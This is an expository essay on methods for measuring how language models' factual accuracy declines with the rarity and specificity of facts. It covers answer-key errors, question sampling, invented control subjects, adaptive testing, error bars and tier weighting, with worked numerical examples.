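Even easy questions can have wrong answer keys, so academic level alone doesn't determine how reliable a key is. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of statistical reasoning, checked by hand every multiple-choice question that at most one model had answered correctly. The samples were tiny, with two wrong keys among 25 questions from a high-school exam and none among eight from a doctoral exam.

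Flagging questions this way works best when most models know the answer. In the deepest tiers, models fail most questions whether or not the answer key is right, so nearly every question would need a manual check.

### How wrong keys bend the depth curve

If a model is truly right on a share a of the questions, a share e of the keys are wrong, and the model never happens to match a wrong key, its measured accuracy is

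a × (1 − e)

The table applies this to two invented models whose true accuracy doesn't change with depth.

| Wrong keys | Model truly right 90% of the time | Model truly right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 40% |
| 3% | 87% | 39% |
| 10% | 81% | 36% |
| 20% | 72% | 32% |
| 30% | 63% | 28% |

If 3% of the answer keys are wrong in the shallow tier and 30% in the deep tier, the stronger model's measured accuracy falls by 24 points between the tiers, even though its true accuracy is the same in both. The measured gap between the two models also shrinks, from about 49 points to 35, because a more accurate model loses more points to wrong keys.

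Measures of guessing change even more. Suppose the stronger model answers 5% of the questions wrongly and declines another 5%, so its true conditional hallucination rate is 50%. If 30% of the keys are wrong, the grader also marks correct answers to 27% of the questions as wrong. The measured rate rises to 32 / 37, or 86%, which makes a fairly cautious model look like one that nearly always guesses.

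Wrong answers in the key distort results most when researchers use models' failures to measure a question's depth. In Li's test, all five questions with corrected answers moved from tier 7 to tier 5, because models had been answering them correctly.

A model's score also rises when it gives the same wrong answer as the answer key. This is most likely when the key and the model's training text share a mistake. Li found that Wikidata gave 2015 as the founding year of Makran Medical College, while Wikipedia gave 2017. A model that had learned 2015 from Wikidata would get credit for it if the key also came from Wikidata.

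In principle, researchers can correct for bad keys by checking a sample from each tier and dividing the measured accuracy by the share of good keys. For the stronger model, 63% / 0.7 gives the true accuracy of 90%. But if they check only 50 questions and find 15 bad keys, the true share of bad keys could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 44%. The corrected accuracy could then range from 78% to 100%, so a useful correction needs a much larger sample.

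Wrong answer keys probably explain only part of the declines researchers have measured. The 33% to 46% failure rate applies to candidate questions, many of which Li discarded or fixed, so the finished test should have fewer errors. Wrong keys also can't explain why a model's accuracy fell when Kandpal and colleagues removed the relevant documents from its training text, because the questions and keys stayed the same.

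### Ways to get better answer keys

Writing each question from a document makes its answer easier to check. A layperson couldn't say from memory which mutation makes influenza resistant to oseltamivir, but could confirm that a clinical guideline lists H275Y. The answer key can still be wrong if the document is wrong or out of date, or incomplete if other answers are also correct. Some documents also take training to understand, as the two postgraduates found.

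People can check answers without a document when they know the facts first-hand. For *MonperrusBench*, Monperrus (2026) asked models for his biography and checked their answers. He is a software engineering researcher who isn't widely known and has no known namesakes. Of the 33 models in his ranking, 13 made no false statements, while Grok 4 made nine and the open-weight gpt-oss-20b made at least ten.

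A person with first-hand knowledge can check claims that a web search can't settle. For example, Grok 4 listed photography as one of Monperrus's interests. A web search might find no evidence either way, but Monperrus knew the claim was false. He also recognised that DeepSeek had credited him with a tool that his former students built without him.

The ranking covers only one person, and it counts errors without adjusting for length. The longest biography was about eight times as long as the shortest, which came from GPT-5 nano, one of the models with no errors. A similar test covering a few hundred people, from the locally known to the famous, could measure how reliability changes with how well known a person is. It would also need fixed questions, so that models couldn't avoid errors by saying little.

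Once a person has found the errors, a model can help check other texts for them, though it can't find new errors by working from a list. Monperrus gave judge models a list of the false statements he had found and asked which ones appeared in each biography. Gemini 3 Pro did best. About 99% of the matches it reported were right, and it found 87.5% of the listed errors in the biographies. It had made four errors in its own biography of him, so the task evidently didn't require knowledge of his life.

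When no one has first-hand knowledge, two experts can check each question independently. If each has a 10% chance of making a mistake, both will be wrong only about 1% of the time, and even then they may give different wrong answers. The benefit is much smaller if they rely on the same source. SimpleQA requires two websites, but this doesn't fully prevent the problem because one site may have copied the other.

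*HLE-Verified* used a more thorough review for faulty questions. Two expert teams separately proposed corrections, models tested these for consistency, and another group of experts chose the final wording. More than a quarter of the exam's questions were still classed as uncertain, so double review can't settle every deep question.

The easiest remedy is to drop disputed questions. An automatic check of Li's test flagged 89 of the 1,400 questions, nearly all for ambiguous names. Without those 89, model size explained slightly more of the variation in accuracy (91% instead of 90%), which suggests that the flagged questions had mostly added noise.

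Dropping questions that reviewers can't settle can make a depth curve too flat. Suppose a deep tier has 200 questions and reviewers can't settle the answers to 70 of them. Those 70 probably cover the least documented facts, so a model might be right on 60% of the other 130 questions but only 30% of the 70. Its true accuracy is about 50%, but the published score would be 60%. In a shallow tier, where reviewers drop almost nothing, the score would hardly change.

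Publishing the number of dropped questions in each tier lets readers work out how much those questions could change the accuracy. In the example, the model's true accuracy is between 39%, if it got all 70 dropped questions wrong, and 74%, if it got them all right. *HLE-Verified* goes further and releases its 689 uncertain questions as a separate set, with notes on why each is uncertain and what kind of expert could resolve it.

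## How to sample questions by depth

Most existing tests can't show how quickly reliability falls with depth, because they contain only hard questions or because the kind of question changes from one tier to the next. A better test would ask comparable questions at every depth and choose them before anyone knows which ones models get wrong. Researchers could build one in six steps:

1. Define the population of facts that the results should describe.
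2. Choose which kinds of depth to measure, and how.
3. Draw subjects at random from an outside source, such as a database or public register.
4. Write linked questions about each subject, from broad to exact.
5. Add invented subjects as controls.
6. Grade the answers, repeat the questions and report a curve.

### Choosing the population

A score applies only to the kinds of facts in the sampling frame, the list from which researchers draw their questions. For example, Giordano and Razniewski built BeQu's frame from Wikipedia by removing subjects with short articles. They then had a language model rate each remaining subject for informativeness, ambiguity and suitability, and dropped any that scored below 3 out of 5. Their results therefore describe well-documented subjects better than they describe Wikipedia as a whole.

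*Blind Men and the Elephant* uses 1,094 closed-book questions about facts from little-read web pages. Its sources sometimes give different accounts of the same fact, so it also tests how many of the verified accounts a model can recall.

Sampling frames can contain errors. Li drew computer scientists from two academic databases, but sixteen names in the deepest tier belonged to people in other fields, including a chemist and a virologist. Li replaced them with computer scientists whose work could be confirmed online.

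A simple random sample of a good frame would still contain too few famous subjects. If 1,000 subjects out of a million are famous, a sample of 800 will probably include one of them or none. Researchers can avoid this by dividing the frame into tiers and drawing the same number from each. They should also record the size of each tier in the full frame, which they need to calculate an average for the whole population.

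### Why models can't supply the deep questions unaided

Li asked GPT-5 for questions in batches of 50, specifying the difficulty, giving examples and rotating the regions and topics. About 82% of the questions fell in the two easiest of the seven tiers, whatever difficulty Li requested.

Li concludes that a model can't reliably write questions beyond its own knowledge. That is probably true, but it can't fully explain the result, because GPT-5 correctly answered 44% of the questions in the sixth tier. It knew many deep facts but rarely chose them when it wrote questions itself. A person asked to name an obscure town might similarly name one that many people have heard of.

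Song, Ding and colleagues compared their search of Wikipedia with a method in which a model devises tests from its own knowledge (*Discovering Knowledge Deficiencies of Language Models on Massive Knowledge Base*, 2025). The Wikipedia search found about 41 times as many failures for the same budget. That ratio is rough because they counted failed paragraphs for one method and failed tasks for the other.

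Models are much more useful for turning documents into questions. Song and colleagues had GPT-4o write questions from Wikipedia paragraphs, and five students checked 1,000 of them and found that every answer matched its paragraph. This doesn't prove that each question has only one right answer or makes sense without the paragraph, so someone still has to check both. But a model can do most of the writing if a database or document supplies the fact.

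### Ways of assigning depth

| Method | What it measures well | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency in text or page views | Rarity of the subject | Misses how often text states the particular fact |
| Level in a taxonomy | Narrowness of a category | Names can give away the answer |
| Expert rating | Training needed to answer | Expensive, and experts may disagree |
| Which models succeed | Difficulty for similar models | Builds the decline into the tiers |

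Frequency is the best default measure of rarity because researchers can determine it without testing any models. In Li's data, a subject's page views correlated at 0.77 with the share of models that answered correctly, though only 78 questions had the necessary data.

Accuracy also depends on the kind of fact. Li found that models did 20 percentage points better on the founding years of journals, and 31 points worse on those of towns and other places, than expected from the number of Wikipedia language editions covering each subject. If one tier had more journals and another had more towns, this difference would be mixed with the effect of rarity. *ComparisonQA* (2024) raises the same objection to earlier tests of rare knowledge, which ask different questions at each level of popularity. Each tier should therefore have the same mix of subjects and the same kinds of question.

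Expert ratings are the natural way to measure how much specialist training a question requires. At least two experts should rate each question independently, before they see the models' results. Tiers based on which reference models answer correctly are better used as a check, because they partly reflect gaps in those models' knowledge.

### Writing linked questions

Questions about the same bridge, for example, could ask for its opening date at three levels of detail:

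- In which decade did it open?
- In which year did it open?
- On what date did it open?

Each question should go in a new conversation, so that an earlier answer can't influence a later one. The wording also shouldn't reveal the answer to a coarser question, as "On what day in 1932 did it open?" does by giving the year.

The questions must also make clear which bridge they mean. Li's revised questions add an identifying detail, such as a country or year, that doesn't reveal the answer. When Li retested candidates for the deepest tier with this detail, about 30% became easy enough for the fifth tier. Identifying details should therefore be similar in every tier. Otherwise, models will get more help with obscure subjects, which may need more explanation.

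The instructions about abstaining should also stay the same at every depth. Li's questions about computer scientists tell the model to say so if it doesn't know the person, but the sample questions about founding years have no such instruction. The first two tiers have no questions about computer scientists, so some of the rise in refusals with depth may come from this difference in wording.

### Adding invented subjects

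Invented subjects measure how readily a model answers when it should abstain. They should have the same form as the real subjects and appear among them in random order.

Giordano and Razniewski's 100 invented subjects include plausible ones, such as the "Valdora Strait", and absurd ones, such as the "Milan Flying Public Transport System". Plausible names are a better match for obscure real subjects, since a model can reject an absurd one from the name alone. Some invented names may also become real, as the "iPhone 19 Pro" on their list easily could.

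A hundred controls give only a rough estimate. GPT-5.4 made up facts about 22 of them, which is compatible with a true rate of about 15% to 31% for similar names.

### Fixed tiers and adaptive tests

The simplest approach is to ask every model the same questions in each tier. However, many of those questions will have an almost certain result, such as when a leading model is asked for national capitals. Adaptive tests use fewer questions by choosing each one based on the model's previous answers.

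They usually rely on item response theory, which estimates a model's ability and each question's difficulty on the same scale. *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (2026) describes its simplest form, in which the chance of a correct answer is:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a controls how sharply P, the chance of a correct answer, rises with ability. When θ equals b, P is 50%. A question provides a²P(1 − P) of information about ability, which is highest at that point. The standard error of the ability estimate is 1 divided by the square root of the total information from all the questions.

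If a is 1, a question with a 50% chance of success adds 0.25 to the total, and one with a 95% chance adds 0.0475. Reducing the standard error to 0.3 would take about 45 questions at 50% or 234 at 95%.

*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) cites a method that needs up to 90% fewer questions, but notes that such methods usually require researchers to calibrate the questions on other models first. In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025), adaptive selection scored 9.9 lower than random selection on the paper's measure of ranking error with ten questions, but only 0.8 lower with 500.

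Adaptive tests bring the circularity back into a depth curve, because their calibration defines a question's difficulty by which models answer it correctly. The formula also assumes that one number can describe a model's ability, but a model trained on many legal documents may answer questions about obscure cases correctly and miss questions about fairly well-known songs. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026) warns that adaptively chosen questions may also stop representing the full test, so the scores need correcting.

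A compromise is to adjust the number of questions in each tier but choose the questions themselves at random. Researchers could start with 50 per tier, then add more to the tiers around the point where accuracy crosses 50%. Each tier would still have a representative sample.

### Searching for failures

A developer who wants to fix a model may care more about finding its errors than measuring how common they are. Song and colleagues designed their search to find errors. It covers 28.8 million Wikipedia paragraphs and starts with 40 random ones. A model writes questions about each paragraph, and if the tested model gets more than half of them wrong, the program looks for paragraphs with similar content. It repeats this until the budget runs out.

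Across eight models, the average error rate was 38% on the questions the search found, compared with 30% for AutoBencher, an earlier method. Both methods look for hard questions, so neither figure estimates how often the models are wrong about Wikipedia. Researchers can use the search to find areas where a model is weak, then draw a new random sample from one of those areas to measure the error rate there.

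*ProEval* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) chooses questions differently for estimating a model's average score and for finding its failures. Its system uses other models' results to predict how a new model will do on questions it hasn't yet answered. To estimate the average, it picks the questions that most reduce the uncertainty in that average. To find failures, it picks questions the model will probably get wrong, along with some whose outcome is uncertain.

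The method needed 8 to 65 times fewer questions than competing methods to estimate scores to within one percentage point. But Huang and colleagues tested it on reasoning, safety and classification, where models' successes and failures follow similar patterns. Its predictions might be less accurate for isolated rare facts, because a model's knowing when one bridge opened is little evidence that it knows when another did.

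### Keeping only the questions that models miss

Discarding the questions that a model answers correctly, as Humanity's Last Exam did, can hide the effect of depth completely.

Keeping only the questions that an older model missed can hide the decline in accuracy with depth. Suppose the older model correctly answers 90% of shallow questions, 50% of medium-depth ones and 10% of deep ones. At every depth, a newer model correctly answers 95% of the questions the older model got right and 35% of those it missed. The newer model's accuracy on the full set of questions is therefore 89%, 65% and 41%, but on the questions the older model missed, it is 35% at all three depths.

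Filtering also affects some models more than others. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) found that filtered sets were harder for every model, but tended to lower the score of the model used as the filter most. *Benchmark Inflation* (2024) gives an example from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. TruthfulQA's creators discarded questions that a version of GPT-3 answered correctly, then wrote more without this filter. Other GPT-3 models did much better on the unfiltered questions. The GPT-3 version used as the filter is no longer available, so researchers can't make a new set in exactly the same way.

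Real people's questions can also be unrepresentative if researchers filter them. *HaluEval-Wild* (Zhu, Yang and Sun, 2024) collected questions that people had asked chatbots but kept only those that were hard for Alpaca, an early model, so error rates on them don't apply to ordinary use.

Researchers can include extra hard questions in a test without this bias if they keep a random sample of the easier ones and give that sample more weight. Suppose the old model misses 400 of 1,000 questions. The researchers keep all 400 and a random 60 of the other 600, and count each of those 60 ten times. If a new model gets 140 of the 400 and 57 of the 60 right, its estimated accuracy on the full set is (140 + 570) / 1,000, or 71%. Without the weighting, the estimate would be 43%.

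### How many questions each tier needs

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends treating a test's questions as a random draw from a much larger population. If a model gets a share p of n independent questions right, the standard error of its accuracy is √(p(1 − p) / n), and the 95% margin of error is 1.96 times that. With 200 questions and an accuracy of 50%, the margin is about 7 percentage points.

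Comparing two models takes many more questions. The table shows the gap that a test has an 80% chance of detecting at the 5% significance level when both models score near 50%. The last column assumes that both models answer the same questions and that their results correlate at 0.5.

| Questions per tier | Margin at 50% accuracy | Margin at 90% accuracy | Detectable gap, separate questions | Detectable gap, same questions |
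|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 14 points | 8 points | 28 points | 20 points |
| 100 | 10 | 6 | 20 | 14 |
| 200 | 7 | 4 | 14 | 10 |
| 400 | 5 | 3 | 10 | 7 |
| 1,570 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 5 | 3.5 |

Detecting a 5-point gap therefore takes about 1,570 questions per model if the models answer separate samples, or about 785 if they answer the same questions. Models tend to miss the same questions, so comparing their answers question by question removes much of the variation caused by which questions were sampled.

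Three questions about each of 200 bridges give less information than 600 questions about 600 bridges, because a model that knows one fact about a bridge is more likely to know the others. Miller accounts for this by calculating "clustered" standard errors, which treat questions about the same subject as related. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, these were about three times as large as the ordinary ones. Clustered errors aren't needed for a single level of detail, such as the year, because each bridge appears only once.

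Underestimating uncertainty seems to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a recent study by Messing, which found that the standard errors reported in typical evaluations are 40% to 60% too small.

### What repeating the questions adds

A model often gives different answers when asked the same question repeatedly. *evalci* (2026) warns that scores from two runs of one model can differ by more than the published gap between two models. Averaging several runs reduces this noise, but not the uncertainty from a limited set of questions.

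Miller gives an example in which the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across the questions. Asking each question four times halves the variance, so a 7-point margin of error shrinks to about 5 points. Asking four times as many questions would shrink it to 3.5. Repeats are still worthwhile for deep questions, because running a model again takes much less work than finding and checking new facts.

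Miller advises against reducing the noise by lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its answers are. Lowering it changes the behaviour the test is supposed to measure and can bias the score.

A stable total can also be misleading, because a model may gain some correct answers and lose others between runs. Jackson and colleagues ran the full AA-Omniscience test only once, because overall scores hardly changed when they repeated it ten times with a few models. Giordano and Razniewski ran each of 20 models five times and used the variation between runs to sort them into nine groups. All the runs used the same 500 subjects, so another 500 might produce different groups.

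*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures consistency directly, using 544 simple prompts in groups of four. One task is to count the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The five best models got 96% to 98% of the prompts right on a single attempt, but averaged 85.8% on a stricter measure that requires consistent success over four runs and closely related prompts.

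These are elementary tasks, and most of the errors involved images, so the results provide little evidence about reliability on deep facts. Kelly and colleagues also filtered the initial prompts, keeping only those that at least one of five models failed at least once in four attempts. This makes models look less consistent than they would on ordinary simple tasks.

The method would still be useful for a depth curve. Suppose two models each score 50% in a deep tier. One always answers the same half of the questions correctly, while the other has a 50% chance on every question. Over four runs, the first model is right every time on 50% of the questions. The second is right every time on only 6%, but at least once on 94%. The second model has probably stored more of the facts, but someone who asks once can't tell which of its answers to trust.

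### Weighting the tiers

An average over all tiers depends heavily on the weight each one gets. In this invented example, most users ask shallow questions:

| Tier | Accuracy | Share of users' questions | Share of all failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 70% | 25% |
| 2 | 80% | 20% | 28% |
| 3 | 40% | 8% | 34% |
| 4 | 10% | 2% | 13% |

Average accuracy is 86% when weighted by use and 56% with equal weights, as in Li's test. The first figure suits estimating how often users get a correct answer, while the second gives more weight to obscure facts. Even with weighting by use, tiers 3 and 4 account for nearly half of the failures but only a tenth of the questions.

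The choice of weights can also change which model ranks first. A second model with accuracies of 97%, 82%, 30% and 5% would score 87% when weighted by use, slightly above the first model. With equal weights, it would score 54% and rank below it.

Usage weights are hard to estimate. If the true shares were 60%, 25%, 10% and 5%, the first model's average would be about 82% instead of 86%. That difference is larger than the roughly 2.5-point margin of error from testing 200 questions in each tier.

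### How deep real users' questions go

The best evidence on this comes from Zhao, Goyal and colleagues (2024), in *WildHallucinations*. They used language models to extract names from one million conversations between people and chatbots, and ended up with 7,917 subjects, ranging from Nigeria to the Jeyam Driving School. For 52% of them, the web pages the researchers collected didn't include a Wikipedia page.

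The researchers asked 15 models for a paragraph about each subject and checked the claims against up to ten web pages. Models without web search did much worse on rarer subjects. The researchers measured rarity by how hard it was for a small language model to predict the subject's name. This is a rough measure, since a well-known product code can be harder to predict than the name of an obscure person with a common name.

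The ranking of models depended on how abstention was handled. Claude 3 Haiku had the highest share of supported claims, 93.4%, but it described only 73% of the subjects. On the 5,891 subjects that all of the top five models described, GPT-4o came first with 95.1%, ahead of Claude 3 Haiku with 93.7%.

The 52% figure shows that people ask about many subjects outside Wikipedia, but the share of questions about those subjects could be much lower, because Zhao and colleagues count each subject once, however many people ask about it. If users asked about 100 famous subjects 50 times each and 108 obscure ones once each, 52% of the subjects would be obscure, but only 2% of the questions would be about them.

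Other choices could make the sample too shallow. The researchers removed ambiguous names and subjects with no usable web pages, and these were probably more obscure than average. They also recorded only the subject, even though someone who mentions Nigeria may want a very specific detail about it. The conversations are from 2024 or earlier, and people may ask today's chatbots harder questions.

To estimate usage weights, researchers would need to sort a random sample of recent factual questions, including repeats, by both rarity and specificity. Until someone does this, it is safer to publish accuracy for each tier and let readers apply their own weights.

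### A sample design

The following test would cover rarity and specificity for one kind of fact. Experts would need to write a separate set of questions to test knowledge that requires specialist training.

| Part of the design | Choice |
|---|---|
| Population | Public buildings and bridges whose exact opening date is on record |
| Source of subjects | Public registers and Wikidata, including subjects without a Wikipedia page |
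| Rarity tiers | Number of documents naming the subject in an open text collection: at least 100,000; 1,000 to 99,999; 10 to 999; fewer than 10 |
| Real subjects | 200 drawn at random from each tier, with the same mix of buildings and bridges |
| Controls | 200 invented buildings and bridges |
| Questions | Decade, year and exact date of opening, in separate conversations |
| Instructions | Permission to say "I don't know", worded the same way every time |
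| Runs | Four, at the model's usual temperature |
| Exclusions | Faulty questions only, removed before testing any model and counted by tier |

This comes to 12,000 answers per model. A program could grade nearly all of them, since they are dates. But the design leaves out subjects with no recorded opening date, which are probably more obscure than the rest.

The results for each level of detail could go in a table like this one, which uses invented figures for the questions about years. The first four columns of results are averages over the four runs.

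| Documents naming the subject | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Conditional hallucination rate | Correct in all four runs | Correct at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 or more | 95% | 4% | 1% | 80% | 91% | 98% |
| 1,000 to 99,999 | 80% | 12% | 8% | 60% | 70% | 89% |
| 10 to 999 | 40% | 24% | 36% | 40% | 25% | 57% |
| Fewer than 10 | 10% | 18% | 72% | 20% | 3% | 20% |
| Invented | – | 15% | 85% | 15% | – | – |

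The depth at which accuracy reaches 50% summarises the curve in one number. In this example, it lies between the second and third tiers, whose midpoints on a logarithmic scale are 10,000 and 100 documents. Accuracy falls from 80% to 40% between them, so a straight line on that scale crosses 50% three quarters of the way along, at about 320 documents. With 200 questions in each tier, the 95% interval is about 170 to 580 documents.

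Separate figures for the decade, the year and the exact date would show how far specificity moves the 50% point. A model might reach 50% at 20 documents for the decade but need 5,000 for the exact date. Because abstentions count against accuracy, a cautious model will need more documents to reach 50% than one that knows the same facts but guesses more. Rerunning the test with an instruction to always give a best guess would show how much of the difference comes from caution.
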